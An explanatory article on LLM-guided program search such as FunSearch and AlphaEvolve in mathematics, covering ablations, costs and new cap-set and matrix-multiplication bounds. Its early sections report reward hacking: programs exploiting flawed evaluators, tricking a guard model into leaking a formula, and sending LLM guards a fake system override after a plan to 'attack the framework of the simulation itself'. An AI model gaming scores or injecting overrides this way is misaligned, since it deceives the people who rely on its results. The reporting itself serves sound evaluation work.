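This happened on the first problem the team tried, which asks for a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible. The evaluator estimated the integral from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with wildly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores because the estimate was wrong. For later problems of this kind, the researchers allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width.

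Erdős asked whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other vertex almost identical. The researchers then fixed the polygon's overall size and divided the error in the distances by the square of its shortest side, so a side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. After this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which were already known to exist, but none with four.

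Another evaluator contained a mathematical mistake. The task was to find the smallest possible proportion of triangles in a large graph for each proportion of edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, which the evaluator plotted as points and joined with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, and smaller was better. But the true minimum is a curve made of arches, and a straight line between the ends of an arch passes below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, and it scored better than the proven optimum.

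The researchers repaired the evaluator by using the fact that the minimum never falls as edges are added and never rises more than three times as fast as the proportion of edges. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve cannot lie above any of these lines, so AlphaEvolve could no longer gain from the gaps between points. Its graphs then approached the correct curve.

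The researchers anticipated a similar problem with the moving sofa, the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions. If the evaluator had checked only those positions, a sofa could have passed through a wall between two of them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor along the whole path. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known optimum. For a three-dimensional version with two turns, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier proposal.

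Exact checks are slower, and the extra time adds up in a search that runs them millions of times. For one problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions.

Evaluators that relied on language models were even easier to exploit. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. The programs evolved to phrase questions so that the model repeated the formula in its answer. The researchers then limited the model's answers to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but many of those answers were wrong.

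In a logic puzzle, cheap language models played three guards: one told the truth, one lied, and one told the truth only about Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that always wins if the guards follow their rules. The strategy earned only $83 on average, because the models made mistakes on questions such as what they would say if asked something else. Rewording the questions helped a little. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulating the guards, with a plan in one of its notes to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final program sent the guards a fake system override ordering them to tell the truth, and it won $110 every time.

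Google now warns AlphaEvolve's customers about such exploits. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends keeping the scoring code where the language model cannot see it and checking that programs have not changed anything outside the permitted blocks. It also advises suspicion of programs that finish within microseconds, because they probably return a stored answer instead of computing it.

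### Where AlphaEvolve failed

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly, so that a search can improve it in small steps. For example, they looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. They scored each arrangement by how far each pair of cylinders was from touching. If they had only counted the touching pairs, moving two cylinders closer together would not have improved the score until they met. AlphaEvolve found a solution, accurate to many decimal places, in two hours. With eight cylinders, it could not get the error below 0.003, probably because no solution exists.

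AlphaEvolve did poorly in number theory. One task was to prove, by an elementary method, a lower bound on how common prime numbers are. The ideal value is 1, and James Joseph Sylvester had reached 0.9926 in the nineteenth century. AlphaEvolve reached 0.938. The researchers had hidden what the problem was, but Tao writes that AlphaEvolve struggled with this kind of problem even with expert hints.

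AlphaEvolve also missed some known constructions. One problem compares the number of distinct sums with the number of distinct differences that a set of whole numbers can produce. The record lower bound, 1.2715, comes from a simple shape in a very high-dimensional space. AlphaEvolve did not find this shape within a few hours and reached only about 1.21.

AlphaEvolve can stall even when its score rewards small improvements. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the aim is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve's score rose with each added term and included partial credit for nearly being able to add the next, but progress slowed at about 200 terms. With a hint about the structure of good sequences, it reached 380. An early choice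 can probably make it impossible to reach 1,160 terms long before the sequence stops growing.

A nearly perfect score also doesn't mean that a solution is close. Another problem is to find the largest number of points one can place in the plane, with no three on a line, without any k of them forming a convex polygon. AlphaEvolve tried to place 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points, and for every k up to 8 it found an arrangement with just one such polygon. For k = 6, the arrangement had 17 points and one convex hexagon. But mathematicians have proved that any 17 points with no three on a line contain a convex hexagon, so no search could have found an arrangement without one.

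Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", where the main obstacle is the time needed to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

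## Which parts of these systems do the work

When one of these systems sets a record, the result could be due to the language model, the evolutionary selection that decides which programs the model is given next, the computing time spent running candidates, or the people who wrote the skeleton and the evaluator. One way to separate these causes is an ablation, which removes one part and measures how much worse the results become.

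DeepMind published ablations for both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. It has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other researchers have built open-source versions and run experiments on those. The best known are OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The open-source versions can also produce new results. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system based on OpenEvolve to find tables of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible without a forbidden pattern.

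### Removing parts of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch on the symmetric list of 3,003 words of length 15, one of the steps towards the growth constant of 2.2202. They ran each version five times:

| Version | Change | Runs that found all 3,003 words |
|---|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | none | 2 |
| No merging | each prompt shows one earlier program instead of two | 1 |
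| Less diversity | one island instead of several | 0 |
| No evolution | each prompt shows only the starting program | 0 |
| No skeleton | the program must output the whole ranked list of words | 0 |

Removing the skeleton or the evolution worsened results the most. With a single island, FunSearch still found large lists. Five runs are too few to say much about smaller differences, such as two successes versus one.

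The test also understates what people contributed. Even the version without a skeleton kept the greedy algorithm and the restriction to symmetric lists, which makes the search space far smaller.

The DeepMind team ran similar tests on AlphaEvolve. For matrix multiplication, they removed in turn evolution, the background information in the prompt, the evolving instructions, the larger language model, and the freedom to change more than the loss function. Each removal worsened the results for the same amount of computing. On the problem of spheres touching a central sphere, removing either evolution or background information also worsened the results.

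### The language model

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested whether FunSearch needs a language model by replacing the model with code that randomly inserted, deleted or changed operations such as additions and logarithms. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 words short of the full list of 3,003.

The researchers were still surprised at how well random edits did, and they credited the skeleton and the evolution. With Edel's construction, even a list 240 words short would give a growth constant of about 2.2191, compared with 2.2195 for the full list and Tyrrell's 2.2180. But the random edits took a lot of preparation, which a language model makes unnecessary. The researchers tried to make the edits capable of reproducing FunSearch's best programs and kept finding operations they had left out.

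The model doesn't have to be especially good. FunSearch never found the full list with StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, but the lists it did find were large enough to beat the old bound on the growth constant. The researchers estimate that a run of two million programs with StarCoder costs $800 to $1,400.

Georgiev and colleagues compared two models in AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation problem, which is to find how flat a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself can be. The stronger model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were equally long, it did the same job for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price. Beating the published record with the cheaper model cost a few dollars.

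Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *CODEEVOLVE*, where they used the open-source system CodeEvolve to pack 26 circles into a square. Beating AlphaEvolve's result took about 900 calls and $6 with an open model of 30 billion parameters, and about 400 calls and $35 with Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

These results are compatible with AlphaEvolve's ablation, in which using only a small model made the results worse. A strong model produces better suggestions per call, though a weak one can produce better results per dollar. But the weak model's extra calls take more computing time to test, which matters when each test takes hours. Some problems also seem to be beyond weak models. In the search for Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

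Georgiev and colleagues noticed that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one. They suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though usually worse, add variety to the search.

### Evolution and repeated sampling at equal cost

Evolutionary prompts are long because they contain earlier programs, so generating each new program takes more compute than writing one from scratch. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of programs therefore give evolution more compute.

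*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) measured this difference using logs from 600 runs of OpenEvolve and two related systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five problems, all using GPT-5 mini. For comparison, the same model also wrote 8,000 programs per problem from the task description alone. An evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent one. On average, independent sampling could therefore make almost six times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

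The table compares the best scores at equal cost:

| Problem | Evolution compared with independent sampling |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 23–28% better |
| Packing circles in a square | 1–4% better |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2–4% better |
| Sending data between cloud servers | from 1% worse to 5% better |
| Scheduling language-model servers | equal |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution does well on this problem because small changes to a good program keep improving it. On the other problems, a newly written program is almost as good as a modified one.

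Counting tokens reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%, a smaller difference than the paper's title suggests. Removing programs that exploited the evaluator mattered more. In transaction scheduling, the best evolved program scored five times as high as independent sampling by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, the lead of the system that produced it fell to 2%.

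A lead of a few percent can also be valuable in mathematics. AlphaEvolve's record for packing 11 cubes was an improvement of only 0.6%. Evolution might gain from a larger budget, because its scores were still rising at the end of the comparison, while independent sampling had almost stopped improving on most problems.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a third approach, refinement, in which the model repeatedly revises one program using its test results. The tests used 40 programming contest problems, such as planning a patrol route, where the aim is the best possible score. Each method had 600,000 tokens per problem, or about $4 worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6, including tokens for model calls that wrote no program.

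| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate refinements of six steps each | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: short refinements, most starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |

In a separate comparison, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below both forms of short refinement. The difference between FlashEvolve and one long refinement was statistically clear when the methods could test their programs on five public cases, but not when they could test them on 50.

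ShinkaEvolve did badly partly because earlier programs filled almost half of each prompt, which left fewer tokens for writing new ones. It also gained less from each program. With twice the budget, it tested more programs than FlashEvolve had but still scored 108 points lower.

The experiment has limits. Xu and colleagues used their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. An evolutionary search also has little time to develop over 27 programs, and AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands. The results depend on the model too. With Gemini 3 Flash, the five methods tested finished within 42 points of one another.

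Both studies found that, at equal cost, putting earlier programs in every prompt brings little benefit over independent sampling on most problems. Xu and colleagues also found that learning from test results helps. In their experiments, the model fully repaired 52% of partly failing programs at the next step when it saw detailed feedback, but only 36% when it saw just the score and the number of valid cases.

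Assumpção and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about evolution. They tested CodeEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's problem instances, and it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five. They then compared the full system with a simpler evolutionary search and with a version that used no evolution, and the full system did best on every problem. For packing 26 circles, the simpler search needed more than twice as many tests to reach the same result. For packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve.

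Part of this conflict may arise because Assumpção and colleagues counted tests rather than tokens. If the full system's prompts use several times as many tokens, halving the number of tests may not reduce total token use. This could fully explain the result for 32 circles only if the other two versions would have caught up with a larger budget. However, the improvement over AlphaEvolve in that case was about 0.06%, and each version was run only three times.

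The evidence on islands also conflicts. FunSearch did worse with a single population, and CodeEvolve's results depended on how programs moved between islands. But *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) found no benefit from multiple islands in preliminary tests and set several records with one.

### Which edits raise the score

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems on six mathematical problems and ten contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well with people's labels for a sample of 200 edits.

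The most common type of edit changed a number in the program, such as a step size, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the program faster or changed its overall structure. They were 3.6 times as high for edits that added an outside software library, although there were only 104 of these and the language model was unreliable at identifying them.

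Much of the search was wasted. About 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to ones it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In a typical mathematical run, the best program was only six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to it.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether conventional tuning could replace the later rounds. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only the numbers in the code, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the entire run. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521, while an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning. Evolution's lead on that problem in the study by Oved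 and colleagues may therefore come partly from slow parameter tuning.

Evolution seems to find better settings more easily than new ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that evolving code alone raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 rounds. Its system, DeepEvolve, did better by researching possible approaches before writing code.

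### Circle-packing records for $28

One recent set of records came from a simple system. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes about 400 lines of Python that ran overnight on a home computer, with no database of programs and no islands. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 receives the best program so far, a table of scores and a list of recent ideas, and writes a complete replacement.

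The task was to place a given number of circles of any size in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. For $27.72, the system improved ten records in Packomania, an online catalogue of packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%. All ten were for packings of 101 to 114 circles.

But the starting program, a simple conventional solver, beat all ten records before the language model changed it. Judging by the total scores, the starting program accounts for about three-quarters of the gain. The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, so adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. Sander's system set no records for 26 and 32 circles, which researchers have studied much more.

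The model improved the solver, mostly in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96 and added 0.57 to the total score. The other nine rounds cost $22.76 and added 0.02.

Computing time alone can also produce records. Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved a program to pack 11 regular hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. They then ran the finished program for longer on other numbers of hexagons, without evolving it further, and it set records for 12, 15 and 16. Using more computing power at once can make the search faster but less efficient. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve beat a record sooner with 20 parallel processes than with two, but needed more calls to the model in total.

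### How people divide up the problem

Kravatskiy and colleagues also tested the effect of a human design decision. In a typical AlphaEvolve experiment, the model writes a complete search program. In ImprovEvolve, it instead writes three functions: one creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it by a chosen amount. A fixed, human-written loop alternately disturbs and improves the best arrangement, keeping only changes that help.

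The researchers compared the two approaches using the same evolutionary system and settings, with three runs each. The average side of the larger hexagon was 3.9309 with complete programs and 3.9261 with three functions. The difference is about a third of AlphaEvolve's improvement on the best human result, from 3.9434 to 3.9301.

An expert improved the program further by replacing its standard optimisation method and adjusting a few settings, which led to records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make similar small changes, the results got worse. One of its edits reduced the variety of starting arrangements that the search depended on.

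Another experiment started from AlphaEvolve's best solution to an autocorrelation problem, a function with 50,000 steps. An expert changed the evolved program so that it could use 1.6 million steps, which raised the record from 0.96102 to 0.96258.

### Months of refining goals and scores

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve. They spent nine months developing an interface with experts inside Google DeepMind, then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The outside mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, and several published papers on their results.

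Users rarely stated a problem well at first. They typically started with a rough description, ran a short experiment, looked at pictures of the results and changed the setup before starting a run of several days. The internal experts had spent many months learning which goals and scores worked. For the problem of spheres touching a central sphere, for instance, they found that search mode worked better than asking for the spheres' positions.

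One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The score counted only the number of planes, so it did not measure progress among unsuccessful attempts. The mathematician asked about giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but worried that slicing 99% of them might be a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the DeepMind team proposed a large penalty for missed edges, which lets AlphaEvolve's search pass through incomplete solutions but still favours complete ones.

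The mathematicians also spent time closing loopholes in the evaluators. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". One program defined a new kind of list that would give the evaluator a false length. Bäuerle and colleagues added an AI assistant that looks for common loopholes before an experiment begins, but programs still exploited others.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that good advice in the prompt almost always improved the results. Neither they nor Bäuerle and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment, and both groups include people who worked on AlphaEvolve. But the claim fits the ablations, in which removing the skeleton or the background information made the results worse.

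Georgiev and colleagues estimate that preparing a problem took at most a few hours. This is consistent with the months of refinement because they already had experience with the system, and they say that their prompts improved with practice. The interface now includes an assistant that gives newcomers some of the benefit of that experience by turning a short description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluator.

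## Cap sets since FunSearch

As of December 2026, the growth constant for cap sets lies between 2.2292 and 2.7551. The upper bound is still Ellenberg and Gijswijt's from 2016. The lower bound has risen three times since FunSearch's 2.2202, and most of the gain came from new constructions rather than larger searches.

### X-evolve: a longer list of words

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) kept FunSearch's problem description and greedy skeleton and searched for a larger admissible set, the kind of list of code words that Edel's construction requires. FunSearch's longest words had 24 symbols, 17 of them non-zero. *X-evolve* found a set whose words have 27 symbols, 19 of them non-zero, which raised the bound from 2.2202 to 2.2203.

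Unlike FunSearch, the system has the language model mark parts of its program as tunable and list several options for each. A program with three tunable parts and three options for each represents 27 programs, and the one behind the new record represents about 10¹⁵. A conventional search then tries combinations. It gives each option the best score of any program that contained it, and increasingly favours the options with high scores. When the score stops rising, the system discards the weaker options and stores the program for later prompts. Zhai and colleagues report that this takes up to a hundred times fewer calls to the model than earlier methods.

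They also gave the model a hint to compare each symbol with the symbols a fixed distance before and after it, wrapping around at the ends, which they say helped greatly. The hint resembles the pattern the DeepMind researchers had found by reading FunSearch's 792-word program.

X-evolve's bound may never have been the best known to specialists. In a 2024 talk, *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*, Ellenberg mentioned that Eric Naslund had recently beaten FunSearch's bound. Naslund publicly announced a bound of 2.22175 on 8 September 2026. He was working on the problem long before FunSearch, as *Upper Bounds for Sunflower-Free Sets* (Naslund and Sawin, 2016) cites an unpublished manuscript of his on lower bounds for cap sets. His approach is therefore unlikely to have come from program search, although FunSearch's result may have encouraged him to return to it.

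### No finite cap set is the best possible

The rate of a cap set in dimension n, meaning the n-th root of its size, is a lower bound on the growth constant. Sean Eberhard asked whether any cap set has a rate equal to the constant, and the question appeared again in the editorial introduction to Tyrrell's paper. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations over Finite Fields*, proved that none does, because for every cap set there is another in a higher dimension with a better rate.

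Their proof is short, and a small case shows how it works. Take the cap set {1, 2} in dimension 1, whose rate is 2. From it, they build two cap sets in dimension 2:

- A₁ = {11, 12, 21, 22}, all pairs of points from the original set
- A₂ = {20, 02, 01, 10}, the pairs (x + y, x − y) for the same x and y

Neither set contains 00, and a point of A₁ plus a point of A₂ never gives 00. Now divide ten coordinates into five blocks of two and take the union of these products:

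- 00 × A₂ × A₂ × A₂ × A₂
- A₁ × 00 × A₂ × A₂ × A₂
- A₁ × A₁ × 00 × A₂ × A₂
- A₁ × A₁ × A₁ × 00 × A₂
- A₁ × A₁ × A₁ × A₁ × 00

As in Edel's construction, the 00 blocks ensure that three points that are not all in the same product never sum to zero. If two of the points lie in one product, the third is nonzero in the block where they have 00. If all three lie in different products, the middle one has 00 in a block where one of the others has an element of A₁ and the other has an element of A₂, and these do not sum to zero.

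The union is therefore a cap set. Each product has 4⁴ = 256 points, so the union has 1,280, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the plain product. The rate rises from 2 to about 2.045.

With r blocks, any cap set A in dimension n gives r|A|^(2r−2) points in dimension 2nr. This is more than the plain product gives when r exceeds |A|². Edel used the four-block pattern in the first round of his construction.

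The theorem hardly changes the numerical record. Hametner and Tyrrell calculate that applying it to the bound of 2.2203 would improve only the 452nd decimal place. But it shows that no search for a finite cap set can yield the exact growth constant. The proof uses nothing that FunSearch found, and the paper's acknowledgements mention no help from AI.

### Building blocks that contain lines

The bounds of Edel, Tyrrell and FunSearch all come from products whose building blocks are themselves cap sets. Lu's construction, from November 2026, does not require the building blocks to be cap sets.

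Requiring every block to be free of lines can rule out larger cap sets. Suppose each block is a single coordinate. A line-free block can use only two of the three values, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points. Allowing all three values and choosing the combinations jointly makes nine points possible. With six coordinates, the requirement limits the set to 64 points, when 112 are possible.

The difficulty is that many such choices then have to fit together without creating new lines. Lu handles this with two colours, and illustrates the idea with a set of six points in dimension 3. Call the value 0 "marked" and the values 1 and 2 "ordinary". Two marked values and one ordinary value never sum to zero, since 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. Now take all points with two marked coordinates and one ordinary one:

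100, 200, 010, 020, 001, 002.

Suppose three of these points sum to zero. A coordinate with two marked values and one ordinary value cannot sum to zero. If the points have their ordinary values in three different positions, every coordinate has this combination. If exactly two points have their ordinary value in the same position, the coordinate where the third has its ordinary value has this combination. All three points must therefore have the same layout of colours. Within one layout, the ordinary values sum to zero only if they are all equal, so the three points are identical.

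Six points is a poor result in dimension 3, but the argument generalises. The colours alone force the three points to have the same layout, so the values for each layout can be chosen independently. This still works when every coordinate is replaced by a larger block, with a marked set and an ordinary set of allowed values. Both sets may contain lines, provided that two marked values and one ordinary value never sum to zero. For each layout, one then chooses combinations of values that together form a cap set.

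A 1997 paper by Walter Deuber, Paul Erdős and three colleagues provides many layouts. It contains a family of 352 subsets of a 14-element set. No set in the family contains another, and no three form a "sunflower", meaning three different sets in which every two have exactly the same elements in common. So for any three sets in the family that are not all the same, some element belongs to exactly two of them. If membership means "marked", this is the condition the colours must meet. The six-point example uses the family {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}.

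Lu links 14 layouts in a ring, using two of the 14 elements to connect one layout to the next. Of the other twelve, ten stand for seven-dimensional blocks and two for single coordinates. One block in the ring holds the entire construction from the previous level, so the construction can grow indefinitely, by 1,000 dimensions per level.

Lu builds the seven-dimensional blocks from FunSearch's 512-point cap set in dimension 8. Deleting one coordinate makes 160 pairs of points coincide. The 160 resulting points, plus 22 others, form the marked set. The ordinary set consists of the 200 points that do not sum to zero with any two of the 160.

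In the ordinary set, 64 points lie on no line. The remaining 136 fall into groups of 64, 8 and 64, and every line contains one point from each group. For lines, the three groups behave like the three values of one coordinate, so a cap set in many dimensions determines which combinations of groups to use. A better lower bound on the growth constant improves the construction, which in turn gives a better lower bound. Starting from the trivial bound of 2, the first round gives 2.22887 and the second 2.22917. Further rounds converge to about 2.22921.

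Lu, an independent researcher, does not say whether AI helped with the work. The paper gives no figure for a different starting set, so it is unclear how much the result depends on using FunSearch's 512-point set. That set did not improve the growth constant in 2023. The improvement came from the 237,984 words, which Lu's construction does not use.

| Bound | Announced | Gain | Source | Link with program search |
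|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2202 | December 2023 | 0.0022 | FunSearch | found the list of words |
| 2.2203 | August 2025 | 0.0001 | Zhai and colleagues | found a longer list with FunSearch's skeleton |
| 2.22175 | September 2026 | 0.0014 | Naslund | none known |
| 2.2292 | November 2026 | 0.0075 | Lu | uses FunSearch's 512-point cap set |

The last two constructions together raised the lower bound by about 0.009, four times FunSearch's gain. Judging by the history in the online table *The cap set constant*, Lu's improvement is the largest since 1994, slightly ahead of Edel's in 2004. Lu's bound also exceeds 2.225, a value that Tyrrell had calculated would require words of length 54 with his method. The lower bound is still more than 0.5 below the upper bound.

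### Better codes from a conversation

FunSearch and X-evolve also searched for codes that allow error-free communication. The symbols of an alphabet sit in a circle, and a receiver may confuse each one with its neighbours. A code is a set of words in which any two differ by more than one step around the circle in at least one position. With seven symbols, the one-letter words 0, 2 and 4 form a code, and longer words allow better rates. As with cap sets, codes can be multiplied together, so a code with M words of length d proves that the limiting rate, called the Shannon capacity, is at least the d-th root of M.

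FunSearch found a record code of 754 words of length 4 for eleven symbols, and X-evolve one of 19,946 words of length 5 for fifteen symbols. Neither raised the bound on the capacity, because known codes of other lengths already had better rates. Itty, Rosin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles*, improved four of these bounds in July 2026 through ordinary web conversations with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro:

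| Symbols in the circle | Previous bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.257865 | 3.258020 |
| 11 | 5.289572 | 5.289773 |
| 13 | 6.274305 | 6.300109 |
| 15 | 7.301397 | 7.301399 |

The researchers gave the model the best code they knew, a word length and a number of words to beat. The model wrote search programs, ran them and returned the codes, which the researchers checked. For seven symbols, the starting point was a code with 367 words of length 5. Its product with itself has 134,689 words of length 10. The model first added one word to this total, and after repeated requests to go further, it reached 134,753. The final code drops the 5,808 words of the product in which either half is one of eight particular words, and adds 5,872 new ones.

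For thirteen symbols, the model used linear algebra to reduce a search over words of length 6 to a search over words of length 4. A random search then found 370 suitable words of length 4, each of which gives 169 words of length 6, for a total of 62,530. The conversation included a program search, but the model chose what to search for and wrote the programs itself, without a human-written skeleton or a population of earlier programs.

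Itty and colleagues had spent more than three months on other attempts, including search programs written with generative AI, without reaching these results. They think mathematical knowledge made the difference. People still chose which word lengths to try, and the first conversation about fifteen symbols failed.

### Sets without evenly spaced points

A progression-free set contains no three distinct points x, y and z with x + z = 2y. Cap sets are progression-free sets of vectors modulo 3. For vectors of length n modulo a larger number m, the best constructions have about (cm)ⁿ points, and researchers try to increase c. On 29 November 2026, Elsholtz and Roth's *A Tower of Reducible Sets* raised c from 0.5401 to 0.5549.

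Their building blocks, like Lu's, may contain the forbidden pattern, but one must be able to remove a block's points one at a time without ever removing the midpoint of two remaining points. The set {0, 1, 2} modulo 5 qualifies, even though it is a progression, because one can remove 0 first.

The long vectors in which every element of the small set appears equally often form a progression-free set. Suppose three different vectors of this kind satisfied x + z = 2y. Among the elements that appear at positions where the vectors differ, let a be the first in the order of removal. It cannot be the midpoint, so at those positions a appears in x or z but never in y. The vectors agree at all other positions, so a appears less often in y than in at least one of x and z, which contradicts the equal counts. This method gives nothing new for cap sets, because modulo 3 every point of a line is the midpoint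 of the other two.

The continuous version of the problem asks for the largest such region in a square whose opposite edges are joined. The previous record area was 7/24, or about 0.2917. Adam Zsolt Wagner had used AlphaEvolve to search for larger regions and found many of about that size, but none larger. Elsholtz and Roth reached 0.2943, which by itself raises c to 0.5425. The rest of the gain comes from a new way to build a region in one more dimension. Unlike taking plain products, this step increases c, and it can be repeated.

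Elsholtz and Roth write that Claude contributed to the search for the constructions, to the proofs and to the programs that check them. The searches themselves used conventional methods, such as linear programming over a restricted class of shapes. One search produced a region with a simple outline, which Elsholtz and Roth turned into a formula. They then worked out which features of the step from two to three dimensions would hold in general.

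AlphaEvolve did succeed on a related problem. *Large Solution-Free Sets via Combinatorial Degenerations* (Hametner and Solymosi, 2026) studies how large a set of whole numbers up to N can be if it contains no nontrivial solution to 3x + y = 2z + 2w. The best lower bound had been about N^0.5 since 1993, and improving it was Problem 16 on Ben Green's list of open problems. Hametner and Solymosi proved that a small set of vectors with a suitable order of removal yields a large set of whole numbers. AlphaEvolve then found such a set, made up of 15 of the 125 vectors of length 3 modulo 5, which raises the exponent to log 15 / log 125, or about 0.5608. The mathematician Bhavik Mehta independently obtained a similar bound.

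### How far program search revived the problem

Program search did more to extend the old approach to cap sets than to start a new one. FunSearch improved on Tyrrell's bound, although Tyrrell had expected little from further computer search. X-evolve's much smaller gain suggests that longer lists of words were giving diminishing returns. The larger gains required new ways to combine cap sets, and Ellenberg observed that FunSearch did not seem to learn even the plain product rule.

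FunSearch's most lasting contribution may be the 512-point cap set. As with AlphaEvolve's 15 vectors, the search found a small object that people could not easily have written down, and a separate theory turned it into a general bound. FunSearch also brought the cap set problem much more attention, but the evidence does not show that this led to the later constructions. Naslund's work and the question that Hametner and Tyrrell answered both have other origins, and Lu's layouts are almost thirty years old.

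## The exponent of matrix multiplication in 2026

At the start of August 2026, the best upper bound on ω was 2.371339, and nobody had proved a lower bound above 2. That month, AlphaEvolve helped lower the upper bound by less than 0.0002 using the laser method. By the end of November, an OpenAI reasoning model had proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

### How the laser method becomes an optimization problem

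The laser method extracts many independent matrix products from large powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. In the version behind the latest records, computing one copy of the tensor takes seven multiplications, so computing the product of N copies takes about 7ᴺ. This product divides into a very large number of blocks, many of which are matrix products.

An algorithm cannot use all the blocks, because they overlap. It sets some variables to zero, which deletes every block that contains them, until the remaining blocks are independent. Suppose this leaves p products of n-by-n matrices. A theorem of Arnold Schönhage then gives

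p · n^ω ≤ 7ᴺ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by N turns this into

ω ≤ (log₂ 7 − E) / M,

where E = (log₂ p)/N measures how many products remain and M = (log₂ n)/N measures how large they are. Strassen's scheme gets one 2-by-2 product from seven multiplications, so it has E = 0 and M = 1, and the formula gives his bound of 2.807.

The remaining choice is the proportions in which to keep the different types of block. Keeping larger blocks raises M, while keeping a more varied selection raises E, because it can be arranged in more ways. The deletion process cannot distinguish some unwanted blocks from wanted ones, so the formula for E subtracts a penalty for them. Any permitted set of proportions describes a real family of algorithms and therefore proves a bound on ω. Poorly chosen proportions give a weaker bound, but it is still valid, so the proof doesn't require finding the best proportions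 or trusting the program that searched for them.

### August 2026: seven million parameters

The recursion level of the analysis determines how many copies of the tensor it treats as a unit, four at level 3 and eight at level 4. Larger units allow better bounds, but the size of the problem grows doubly exponentially with the level. The previous record used level 3. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reached level 4, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million, and obtained a bound of 2.371177. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, but it also includes Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, who had set the previous record with three colleagues.

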